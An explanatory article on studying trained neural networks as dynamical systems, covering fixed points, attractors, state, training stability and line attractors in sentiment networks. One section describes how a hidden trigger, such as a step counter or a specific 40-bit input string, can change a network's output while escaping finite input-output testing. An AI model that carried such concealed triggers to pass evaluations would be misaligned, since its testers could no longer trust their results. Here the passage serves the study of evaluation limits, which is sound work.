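# Analyzing Trained Neural Networks as Dynamical Systems

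## Functions, states and three kinds of time in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple operations. It multiplies numbers by stored coefficients, called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

People describe a trained network in two ways. One, the input-output view, treats it as a function that assigns an output to each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines behavioural interpretability in these terms, as the study of a model through input-output pairs from a finite test set, with the model as a black box. Much safety testing fits that definition, since testers send prompts and read the answers.

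The other description treats the network as a dynamical system, something whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Engineers and physicists have long described pendulums, ships and electrical circuits this way, using concepts of memory, stability and long-run behavior. These concepts would be useful for AI safety if they helped researchers identify something important that a record of inputs and outputs would miss, such as a hidden state that lasts through a conversation or an outcome to which a system keeps returning.

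### Weights, loss and two kinds of network

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short on training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the training text. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step.

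A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, write the standard update as

h(t) = g(U x(t) + W h(t−1))

Here x(t) is the current input, h(t−1) is the previous hidden state, and U and W are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. The function g is often tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

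Transformers, the design behind today's language models, take in a whole text at once and pass it through a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. In the standard layer that Barez and colleagues set out, each token's vector receives two updates. For the first, attention scores how well the token matches the others, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to weight the information it adds from those tokens. A small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then works on each token separately and adds the second update. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

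### What a state is

The standard definition of state comes from control engineering. MIT's *Signals and Systems* (2010), a set of course slides, defines the state at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, determines all later outputs. A circuit made only of resistors is memoryless and needs no state, because its output depends only on the present input. An accumulator, which adds up everything it receives, has a state, the running total. What happens next is the same whether a total of 10 came from ten ones or a single ten. The choice of state is not unique, because the same information can take many forms. This matters for language models, where different researchers pick different states for the same process.

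The update rule computes the next state from the current state and the input. The sequence of states it produces is a trajectory.

### One unit, worked through

The smallest useful example is a recurrent network with one unit. Its state is a single number h, its input a single number x, and its update rule is

h' = tanh(2h + x)

where h' is the state one step later. Suppose first that x stays at 0. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, here a solution of h = tanh(2h). There are three: 0, and about +0.9575 and −0.9575.

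Linearization replaces the curve near a fixed point with its tangent there, so each update multiplies a small displacement by the slope. At 0 the slope is 2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 0.02, then 0.04, and the fixed point is unstable. At the outer two points the slope is 2(1 − 0.9575²), about 0.17. Each step there removes more than four fifths of a small displacement, so both points are stable. Any positive starting value ends at +0.9575, so the positive numbers are that point's basin of attraction. The negative numbers are the basin of −0.9575, and 0 is the border between the two.

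Now let the unit rest at +0.9575 and give it a negative input for one step only, with x back at 0 afterwards.

| Step | State after a single input of −2 | State after a single input of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 (input arrives) | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.66 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −0.81 | 0.95 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.96 |
| 7 | −0.95 | 0.96 |
| 8 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

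The threshold is −1.915, where the input cancels the contribution of the old state (2 × 0.9575). A more negative input switches the unit to its other stable state, where it stays long after the input has ended. After a weaker input, the unit returns to its original state. Two copies of this network with the same weights and the same current input of 0 can therefore give opposite outputs. Predicting the output of either copy requires knowing its state or its past inputs.

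Whether an input switches the unit depends on its duration as well as its size. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) analyzes a tanh unit under constant input and finds one, two or three fixed points, depending on that input. With the weight of 2 used here, there are three when the input is between about −0.53 and +0.53, and only one outside that range. Holding the input at −0.6 therefore removes the upper fixed point, and the state starts to fall, slowly around 0.7, where two fixed points have merged and vanished, and then faster. If the input stops after eleven steps, the unit returns to +0.9575. If it stops after twelve, the unit ends at −0.9575, even though the input is less than half as strong as the −1.5 that failed to switch it.

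This behavior is not specific to a weight of 2. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) shows that whenever such a unit has three fixed points, the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. Vecoven and colleagues proved that with no input and a weight of *a*, the unit has a single stable state at 0 when *a* is below 1, and two stable states, one on either side of 0, when *a* is above 1.

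They also tested whether this kind of memory is useful. Their networks received a series of random numbers and had to reproduce the first one at the end. With series of 600 numbers, the better of their two designs reached a mean squared error of 0.0005. Two standard recurrent designs, GRU and LSTM, had errors of about 0.99, and always answering 0 would give an error of about 1. This gap reflects how hard the standard networks are to train more than how much they can store. In a related task, GRU and LSTM did well when the training data also included cases that needed only a short memory, so suitable weights exist, but training on long cases alone failed to find them.

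When the state is a single number and one curve describes how it changes, a reader can find the fixed points exactly with a pocket calculator. This isn't possible for networks with hundreds of interacting units, so researchers search for their fixed points numerically.

### Attractors

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in or close to. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, but an attractor can also be a cycle through several states or something much more complicated. Mathematicians have never settled on one definition. In his lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), John Milnor says that nearly all versions share two ideas: many trajectories converge toward the attractor, and every part of it is essential.

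Milnor himself starts with an attracting set, which must meet three conditions. The update rule maps the set onto itself, trajectories that begin close enough to the set stay near it, and every trajectory that begins in some surrounding region converges to it. The second condition is needed because the third does not imply it. Milnor gives a rule on a circle under which every point eventually arrives at 0, but points just past 0 first travel nearly all the way round. The requirement that every part be essential is also needed. In the one-unit network, the whole interval from −0.9575 to +0.9575 meets all three conditions, but every trajectory except the one that stays at 0 goes to one end of the interval.

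A group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor" because to them it implied a purposeful mechanism that steers evolution. Milnor answered that the word only describes where typical trajectories go and doesn't imply any agency in the attractor that pulls them in. The same caution applies to talk of goal-like attractors in AI systems. The unit above returns to +0.9575 after a small disturbance, but that doesn't mean it has a goal.

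### Depth, training and generation

What counts as time is obvious in a recurrent network, but a transformer language model has several candidates. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) distinguishes three, which he calls clocks: the layers of one forward pass, the training steps and the generated tokens.

Within a single pass, time is depth. With ℓ as the number of the layer,

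x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + F(x(ℓ), ℓ)

The state x(ℓ) consists of the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens after layer ℓ, and F is what attention and the MLP add. The weights and the input text stay fixed. Farid compares the tokens to particles and attention to a force between them. Unlike in the one-unit example, the text enters only once, as the starting state, and each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step.

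Training moves the weights, which Farid collects in one long vector θ:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η P ∇L(θ(t); B(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the batch B(t), and the learning rate η sets the step size. P rescales the gradient. Plain gradient descent omits P, while the optimizer Adam builds it from running averages of past gradients. Farid takes the weights as the state. Under the engineering definition, the state also includes Adam's averages, because the weights and the next batch alone do not determine the next step.

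The stability test from the one-unit network also applies to training. For a single weight θ and a bowl-shaped loss λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η gives θ' = (1 − ηλ)θ. The minimum, θ = 0, is a fixed point with slope 1 − ηλ, and it is stable only if ηλ is below 2. With a curvature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.19, the slope is −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. At a learning rate of 0.21, the slope is −1.1, and each step lands farther away. A minimum of the loss can therefore be an unstable state of training. With many weights, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, and all its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its characteristic directions) must be smaller than 1 in absolute value.

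The last clock ticks once per generated token. If s(n) is the context, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, then the model draws the next token y at random and appends it:

y ~ softmax(z(s(n); θ) / T), s(n+1) = (s(n), y)

A full pass through the layers produces the scores z. The temperature T controls how random the choice of token is. When T is close to 0, the top-scoring token is nearly always chosen, while a high T spreads the probability over many tokens. The context is the state. Because each token is drawn at random, the current state determines only the probabilities of the next state, so generation is a Markov chain.

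*Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning, instead defines the state as a window of the most recent hidden vectors, with a deterministic update. This suits a model that always picks its top-scoring token. If the model samples at random, the sampled token has to enter as an extra input. In a standard transformer whose context window still holds the full text, the text and the weights determine all of these vectors, so the text alone is also a sufficient state between one token and the next.

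The three processes are nested. Generating one token requires a complete pass through the layers. One training step requires many such passes, on text from the training data rather than the model's own samples, and changes the weights that the other two processes use. The processes also differ in speed. Generation does not change the weights, and a training step changes them only in proportion to the small learning rate, so one can usually treat the weights as constant when studying a pass or a conversation.

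Farid notes two exceptions to this separation. A simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt, so a pass through the layers can imitate training. And when developers train a model on text that a model generated, the output of the fast process becomes input to the slow one.

### Where long-run concepts fit only loosely

Fixed points and attractors describe where a system ends up if it runs indefinitely under an unchanging rule. Language models rarely meet those conditions, as Farid points out for each kind of time.

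A pass has between 6 and about 100 layers. Whether that is enough for anything to converge depends on the rate of convergence. A displacement that shrinks by 5 percent per layer still has 74 percent of its size after 6 layers, but less than 1 percent after 100. Researchers therefore replace long-run quantities with measurements over a fixed number of layers. During training, the data and the learning rate change, so a resting point of the update rule at one moment may not be one later.

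During text generation, the context grows by one token at every step, so it never returns to an earlier state. Strictly speaking, generation therefore has neither fixed points nor cycles. Even when a model gets stuck repeating a sentence, only the most recent tokens cycle, while the full context keeps getting longer.

That argument holds while the context can grow, but real models have a maximum window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) studies models that drop the oldest token to make room when the window is full. The number of possible contexts is then finite, and contexts can recur. The paper proves that such a model has a unique long-run distribution over contexts, the same for every prompt. Taken literally, this rules out separate attractors at any temperature above 0, because as long as every token has nonzero probability, the text eventually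 leaves any loop and the prompt's influence fades.

A language model can take a very long time to reach its long-run distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with a vocabulary of two symbols and a window of three, which has only 14 possible contexts. It reached its long-run distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it had still not reached it after a million. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they estimated about 10 to the power 9,632 possible transitions between contexts. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that far fewer contexts matter in practice, because grammar and meaning leave only a few sensible continuations at each point, but its estimate still grows exponentially with the length of the window. No conversation comes close to the long-run limit. When researchers speak of an attractor in generated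 text, they usually mean a pattern that text enters from many prompts and takes a long time to leave.

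## Whether a complete input-output description can leave anything out

Two copies of the one-unit network can receive the same current input and give opposite outputs because their earlier inputs differed. An input-output function can account for this if its input is everything the network has received since it started, but not if its input is only what arrives at the current step.

### The argument for completeness

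The claim that such a function captures all of a network's behavior depends on four premises. The weights stay fixed while the network runs. The update is deterministic, so the same state and input always produce the same result. The network always starts in the same state, such as a hidden state of zeros. The network receives nothing beyond the recorded inputs.

The network starts in state h(0) and uses an update rule F to compute each new state from the previous state and the current input. After the first input the state is F(h(0), x(1)), after the second it is F(F(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), and so on. Each state and each output is therefore a function of the inputs so far. A single function from input histories to outputs determines all of the network's externally observable behavior, including how earlier inputs affect later outputs and when its behavior switches.

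Real systems often violate one of the premises, but the description is usually easy to fix. A language model that samples its tokens at random is not deterministic, so the function has to return probabilities or take the random numbers as inputs. If an agent keeps notes in a file, the description has to include the file too. If a model continues training while people use it, its weights become part of the state and its training data becomes part of the input.

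### State as a set of equivalent histories

The input-output function also determines which states the network must have to compute it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the 1950s how to derive these states from the function. Two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after both, and each state is a set of equivalent histories.

A parity machine reads bits and, after each one, outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The input sequences 1 and 1011 both contain an odd number of 1s, so any continuation produces the same outputs after either one. For example, appending 01 makes both totals even, and appending 00 leaves both odd. All possible input sequences fall into two sets, odd and even. A new 1 moves the machine from one set to the other, and a new 0 leaves it where it was. Someone who knew only the input-output function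 could therefore recover the state and the update rule without examining the machine's internals.

This works in general because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same input follows both. Any continuation of the longer histories, preceded by that input, is a continuation of the shorter ones. When the number of sets of equivalent histories is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest machine with that behavior.

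The sets of equivalent histories do not have to match the basins of attraction. Suppose a tester of the one-unit network sees only whether its state is positive or negative. States of 0.95 and 0.9575 both appear positive, and will stay positive without further input. But a single input of −1.91 makes the first state negative, since 2 × 0.95 − 1.91 is −0.01, and leaves the second positive, since the sum is +0.005. The two histories are therefore not equivalent, even though both lead to the same basin. A description in terms of two basins omits such distinctions, which makes it more useful than the complete function for most purposes.

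### Behavior that tests miss

Nobody has a complete input-output description of a large network, only a finite record of tests, which can mislead testers even if every entry is correct.

Testing single calls can miss behavior that depends on history. If a tester resets the parity machine before every bit, a 0 always gives "even" and a 1 always gives "odd". A machine with no memory that reports only its latest bit would give the same results. If the tester enters 11 without a reset between the bits, the parity machine ends on "even" and the memoryless machine on "odd". A standard transformer receives the earlier turns of a conversation again as text, so one call can contain a long history, but a recurrent network has to process the history or start from the state that the history produced.

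Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how little a single output can reveal. In their simplified version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven outputs no information about the board, yet with 1,000 rows its next move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every valid history. Checking one token at a time is therefore enough if the test covers every history and the model makes no errors, but a nearly perfect score may show very little about whether the model has recovered the rules.

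Vafa and colleagues therefore test directly whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same true state. For histories that lead to different states, they look for continuations that should be allowed after one but not the other. They applied both tests to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose a legal next turn and usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations, and the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

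Even a tester who uses long histories can try only finitely many. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, a sequence of r − 1 inputs is enough to tell apart any two states of a machine with r distinct states, and no smaller number works for every machine. The tester must know r to use this result, and if r is unknown, no algorithm can always identify the machine from outside. If the longest test had n steps, a machine that behaves identically until a counter changes its output at step n + 1 would have produced the same results.

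For example, a network might copy each input bit to its output while counting its steps, then start giving the opposite bit after 1,000 steps. No test of 1,000 steps or fewer can distinguish it from a network that only copies. The change is still part of the function, and a test of 1,001 steps will reveal it. A trigger that depends on the content of the input can be much harder to find. If the network changes its output only after one particular string of 40 bits, each test can be short, but there are about 1.1 trillion strings to try.

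The choice of tests therefore matters a great deal, as Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found with chess. They trained 24 small transformers on records of games and had an opponent play legal moves against each model to see whether it would reply with an illegal one. One of the models had learned to predict the next token from 10 million random games. How often it failed depended heavily on how the opponent chose its moves:

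| How the opponent chose among legal moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The move the model rated most probable | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move that most disturbed a readout of the board from inside the model | 54% |
| The move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply | 97% |

All 24 models made illegal moves. The most effective opponent used only the model's output probabilities and the rules of chess. The opponent with access to the internals used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the position of the pieces from the network's internal vectors. This opponent did worse than random play against all 12 models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board position that the probe reads has no causal role in the choice of the next token. Here a better search over inputs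 helped more than access to the internals, at least through this probe.

### When the training data leave the answer open

Training data are also a finite record, in this case of the behavior developers want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. Standard evaluations are therefore not enough to show that a widely deployed system is safe. The paper calls for a mathematical theory of how patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behavior on new inputs.

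Two networks that behave differently on new inputs have different functions, so a complete input-output description would tell them apart. Researchers have a reason to look inside the networks because nobody can test every new situation in advance. But looking inside helps with this only if they can recognize the relevant difference in the internals before it shows up in behavior. Two networks with the same architecture and different functions must have different weights, but researchers may not be able to tell from the weights how the functions differ.

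The paper also argues that more precise data may not solve the problem. Suppose the intended solution has the lowest loss, but another solution is simpler and only slightly worse. Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to solutions in the light of the data, can prefer the simpler one while examples are few. Leaving out smaller terms, it does so as long as

n / log n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss)

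Here n is the number of examples, and the local learning coefficient measures complexity. The coefficient is lower when the loss constrains the weights less. If the simpler solution's coefficient is 10 lower and its loss is 0.01 higher, it has the advantage until about 9,100 examples.

Stochastic gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so this result does not apply to it directly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complex one. But the simple solution worked on new problems, while the complex one relied on memorization. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training can favor simplicity for a while, but not that the simple solution will be the dangerous one.

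Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that AI can keep advancing by trial and error, as it has so far. Engineers built the first engines by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents followed and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is a good reason to distrust test results when a system operates outside the tested conditions. It is weaker evidence that a usable theory of network internals exists, and the researchers acknowledge that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

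### Facts outside the function

If we disconnect the counter from the output, the counting network still counts its steps but copies its input bits forever. It computes the same function as a network without a counter, and all of its histories are equivalent. No input-output test of any length will reveal the counter, although anyone who can read the hidden state will find it.

The counter doesn't affect behavior while the weights are fixed, but more training could change that. Suppose the counter is connected to the output with a weight of 0. The gradient for this weight is the error at the output multiplied by the counter's value. If both are nonzero, a single training step makes the weight nonzero, and the network's output begins to depend on how long it has been running. A network without a counter can't change in this way, so the same training step can make two networks that compute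 the same function compute different ones.

Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to training even if neither has an unused part. For example, two networks that compute y = a·b·x, one with a = 1 and b = 1 and the other with a = 2 and b = 0.5, both return their input unchanged. A small gradient step changes the product a·b in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the same training example changes the second network's function more than twice as much. Predicting how a model will respond to fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) may therefore require knowing more than its current behavior.

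A complete input-output description can also leave out how a network computes its output. One program can sort a list by swapping adjacent items and another by merging shorter lists, and both return the same result. Trained networks can differ in a similar way, and the Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* measures differences in behavior, internal activity and weights separately.

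For many recurrent networks, the input-output function determines almost everything about the inside of the network. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) studied networks whose units all use the same nonlinear function, such as tanh, and start at zero. They proved that if two typical networks of this kind have the same input-output behavior, they must have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order and some may have all their signs reversed.

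A single unit shows why. Suppose its output changes at the rate c·tanh(b·u) in response to an input u. For small inputs, tanh is nearly a straight line, so only the product c·b matters, and c = 2, b = 1 gives nearly the same rate as c = 1, b = 2. For large inputs, the rate levels off at 2 in the first case and at 1 in the second. The full curve therefore determines both numbers, except that reversing both signs leaves it unchanged. If the unit were linear, only the product could be determined, as in the example of y = a·b·x. The theorem concerns networks in continuous time. *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* also covers networks that update in steps, and *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* reaches a similar conclusion for networks without recurrence.

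All these theorems assume that someone knows the complete function and the general form of the network. They also have exceptions, such as the unused counter. If a unit's connection to the output is zero, its other weights can take any value without affecting behavior. Another exception is two units with identical incoming weights, since only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Random weights would almost never fall exactly on such an exception, but training does not choose weights at random. A network close to an exception is nearly as hard to identify in practice, because a connection with a tiny weight changes the function by less than a tester can measure.

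### Path dependence

Kelly (2026) argues for the dynamical description on different grounds in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*. Kelly accepts that the weights and the input sequence determine a model's behavior in principle, but argues that existing frameworks lack the concepts to ask certain questions. Researchers describe text generation as a series of draws from a probability distribution, as the work of circuits inside the network, or in terms of beliefs and intentions. According to Kelly, none of these descriptions lets them ask whether a model leaves a mode such as refusal less easily than it enters it, or whether how strongly it resists leaving depends on how it got there.

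Kelly proposes to measure this with a ratio:

A = (resistance to leaving a mode) / (resistance to entering it)

Resistance here means the size of the smallest vector that pushes the model out of the mode when added to the residual stream. Kelly predicts a ratio of about 1 if generation is only repeated sampling from a distribution that depends on the context. If modes are attractors, the ratio should exceed 1, and the model should stay in the mode under small pushes and leave it suddenly under larger ones. The test Kelly considers most telling compares two runs that reach an apparently identical state by different routes. If one is harder to dislodge than the other, the path matters. Kelly proposes these tests but reports no results.

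A function from input histories to outputs can express both path dependence and resistance to change. If histories u and v produce the same current output, but some continuation w leads to different outputs after u than after v, then the behavior depends on the path, and u and v are not equivalent in Myhill and Nerode's sense. A tester can measure resistance from outside by finding the smallest input that makes the system switch. Vectors added inside the network are not ordinary inputs, but one can extend the function to include them as additional inputs.

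The one-unit network also shows that a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out attractors. It has two attractors, and an input of about 1.915 in the right direction switches it either way, so the ratio is exactly 1. With a constant 0.2 added to its input, leaving the upper state takes a single input of about −2.35, while entering it from the lower state takes only +1.45. The ratio is then about 1.6 for the upper state and 0.6 for the lower one. With only two modes, leaving one means entering the other, so the ratio can't exceed 1 for both. Kelly's proposal therefore depends on its other signs, the sudden exit and the dependence on the path.

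For a standard transformer, comparing two routes also depends on what "identical" means. If the two contexts contain the same text, the model computes the same probabilities after both, so resistance cannot differ. If the texts differ and only a probe classifies them as the same state, a difference in resistance may just mean that the probe missed part of the state. Kelly's argument then reduces to the practical claim that concepts such as basins and thresholds would let researchers predict behavior that they could not work out from the weights or from a list of probabilities. This is plausible, since two basins summarize how the one-unit network responds to a vast number of histories, but it needs evidence for language models.

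Cognitive science had a similar dispute in the 1990s. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that people and animals are best understood as dynamical systems rather than digital computers. In his account, computation starts with an input, goes through a series of operations and stops with an output, while a dynamical process is always under way and inputs only influence its direction. One of his examples was an experiment in which people wagged both index fingers. At low speeds they could keep up two stable patterns, in phase or in antiphase. The antiphase pattern collapsed as they sped up, and it became possible again only when they had slowed to somewhat below the speed at which it had collapsed.

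*Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a researcher's online notebook, calls the supposed opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided" and recommends critical papers by Chris Eliasmith and Clark Glymour. Artificial networks, at least, can be described either way. A recurrent network on a digital computer carries out an algorithm, and its state is also a list of numbers in which small differences can determine what happens next, as they did for the units at 0.95 and 0.9575.

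## Fixed points in recurrent networks and how they are found

To find fixed points numerically, researchers mostly use a search that Sussillo and Barak developed in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) for networks that were trained rather than designed by hand.

### The search

The search starts with an input that stays constant, because the fixed points depend on the input. For a memory task the input is usually zero, since the aim is to learn what the network retains between inputs. The researcher then measures how fast each state changes:

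q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

Here F(h) is the state one step after h, and the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. (Sussillo and Barak's networks ran in continuous time, so they used the velocity instead of F(h) − h.) The speed q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so an optimizer of the kind that trains networks can look for fixed points by adjusting h to lower q while holding the weights constant.

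Minimizing q finds both stable and unstable fixed points, while running the network leads only to stable ones. In the one-unit network, a state that starts at 0.3 moves to the stable point at +0.9575 when the network runs, but to the unstable point at 0 when an optimizer lowers q. In large networks, the most informative unstable points are often saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it in one or a few. Running the network backward doesn't find saddles either, because it leads only to points that repel in every direction.

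q usually has many minima, and each search finds only one. Sussillo and Barak therefore ran the trained network on its task, picked states at random from its trajectories and started a search from each. They counted the result as a fixed point if q reached zero to within numerical precision. If the search ended at a minimum above zero, they called the result a ghost, like the slow stretch that two merged fixed points left behind in the one-unit network. Researchers can also collect slow points by stopping each search as soon as q falls below a threshold.

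The last step is linearization. Each eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a fixed point describes one characteristic direction, or mode.

| Eigenvalue | Effect on a small displacement | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 in size | It shrinks within a few steps | Forgetting, or restoring a stored value after a disturbance |
| Very close to 1 | It stays almost unchanged | Remembering a quantity |
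| Above 1 | It grows | Deciding between two outcomes |
| A complex pair | It rotates | Producing a rhythm |

An eigenvalue λ also determines how long a memory lasts. If |λ| < 1, a displacement along its eigenvector shrinks to 37 percent of its original size in 1/|ln |λ|| steps, which is called the time constant. The time constant is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

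### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network that stores three bits. It has three inputs and three outputs, and each output must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input while ignoring the other two inputs. The outputs can therefore take eight combinations of +1 and −1.

Searches from 600 states in a 1,000-unit network trained on this task found 26 different fixed points. Eight were stable and served as memories, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. When the network started close to one of these saddles, the side it started on determined which of two memories it reached.

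To check that the network really used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took the transition in which the first bit changes from −1 to +1 and increased the pulse strength from zero in small steps. The trajectories came closer to the saddle each time and fell back, until a slightly stronger pulse carried the state past it to the new memory. Testing pulses of every strength could reveal the same threshold from the outputs alone, but the saddle also shows where the border between the two memories runs nearby, which helps predict the effect of disturbances that nobody has tried.

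The last two fixed points each had four unstable directions and no obvious use. A search can therefore find points that play no part in the task, and an experiment like the one with the pulses is needed to show which ones matter.

Fixed points can also explain behavior that never comes close to them. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying the frequency. For each input, they found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The eigenvalues there predicted a rotation rate that closely matched the specified frequency, even though the state circled the point at a distance.

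### Sentiment as a position on a line

Eight separate fixed points are enough to store three bits, but storing a running total requires a continuous range of states. A line attractor provides this range with a row of fixed points so close together that the state can rest anywhere along it. An input pushes the state along the line, and the state stays where it lands until the next input.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found this arrangement in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four recurrent architectures on three review datasets. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

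With the input at zero, the search found about 500 points where q was below 10⁻⁸, and they lay along a single curve. The curve ran in the same direction as the readout weights, which turn the hidden state into a prediction, so one end corresponded to a positive review and the other to a negative one. Words like "amazing" moved the state toward the positive end and words like "horrible" toward the negative end, while neutral words hardly moved it.

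Linearization breaks this process into parts. If a word comes k steps before the end of the review, each mode contributes

λᵏ (ℓ · Jx) r

to the final state. Jx is the immediate push from the word x, and ℓ picks out how much of that push enters the mode. The vector r is the direction in which the mode stores it, and λᵏ is the fraction that survives to the end. In the slowest mode, positive and negative words had opposite effects at all the fixed points, and r pointed along the line.

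This mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the first word keeps about 84 percent of its effect in the slowest mode and 17 percent in the other two. The line therefore lets the network give early and late words nearly the same weight.

The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 percent. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and a linearized copy of the LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. But a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so adding up evidence is evidently enough for most of the task.

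A network that only adds up word scores ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their networks with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs but not where. The classifier got 93.4 percent of Yelp reviews right, against 95.1 percent for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent designs. The line attractor therefore explains most of what these networks do, partly because the task requires little more than adding up word scores.

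Phrases like "not bad" remained unexplained. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a GRU trained on an artificial language in which "extremely" affects the next word and "not" affects the next four. The paper again found a line attractor, with one eigenvalue close to 1, and traced the modifiers' short-lived effects to other eigenvalues.

In classifiers with more than two categories, the fixed points can be arranged quite differently from the line found in sentiment networks. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied recurrent networks that sort users' requests by intent, or what the user wants, in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*. When all intents were equally common in the training data, the hidden states ended in a separate region for each intent, aligned with the readout weights for that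 intent. When some intents were rare, their regions degraded. The number and type of fixed points varied with the recurrent design and the network's parameters, so no single arrangement held across the networks.

The analysis distinguishes two reasons why a network may fail on a rare intent. The states for that intent may overlap with those for another, or they may form a clear cluster that the readout weights misclassify. Accuracy on that intent would be low in either case, but the remedy may differ.

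Researchers are still finding line attractors in new settings. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* reports a separate line attractor for each question in networks that judge causes and effects. The lines are grouped mainly by the cause each question is about.

### Where the search falls short

Researchers have to decide how slow a point must be to count as fixed. *JEDI* (2026) used a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. The choice matters because a memory can last long enough for its task without being permanent. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to remember two numbers. They found a sheet of slow points but only two true fixed points. The network's state drifted along the sheet when they ran it for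 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

Continuous attractors are also fragile. If a small change in the weights lowers an eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.99, the memory shrinks from about 1,000 steps to about 100. A change of the same size would hardly affect a stable fixed point with an eigenvalue of 0.2. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights of their averaging network, the sheet stayed in roughly the same place, but the states on it moved faster and the output drifted. Even so, the mean squared error stayed below 0.01.

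The theory behind linearization is weakest for memory held on a line attractor. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out that the theorem justifying it applies only to hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue at every point. They add that this has caused no major problems in practice. A more practical difficulty is that the search doesn't show which fixed point to linearize around at a given moment.

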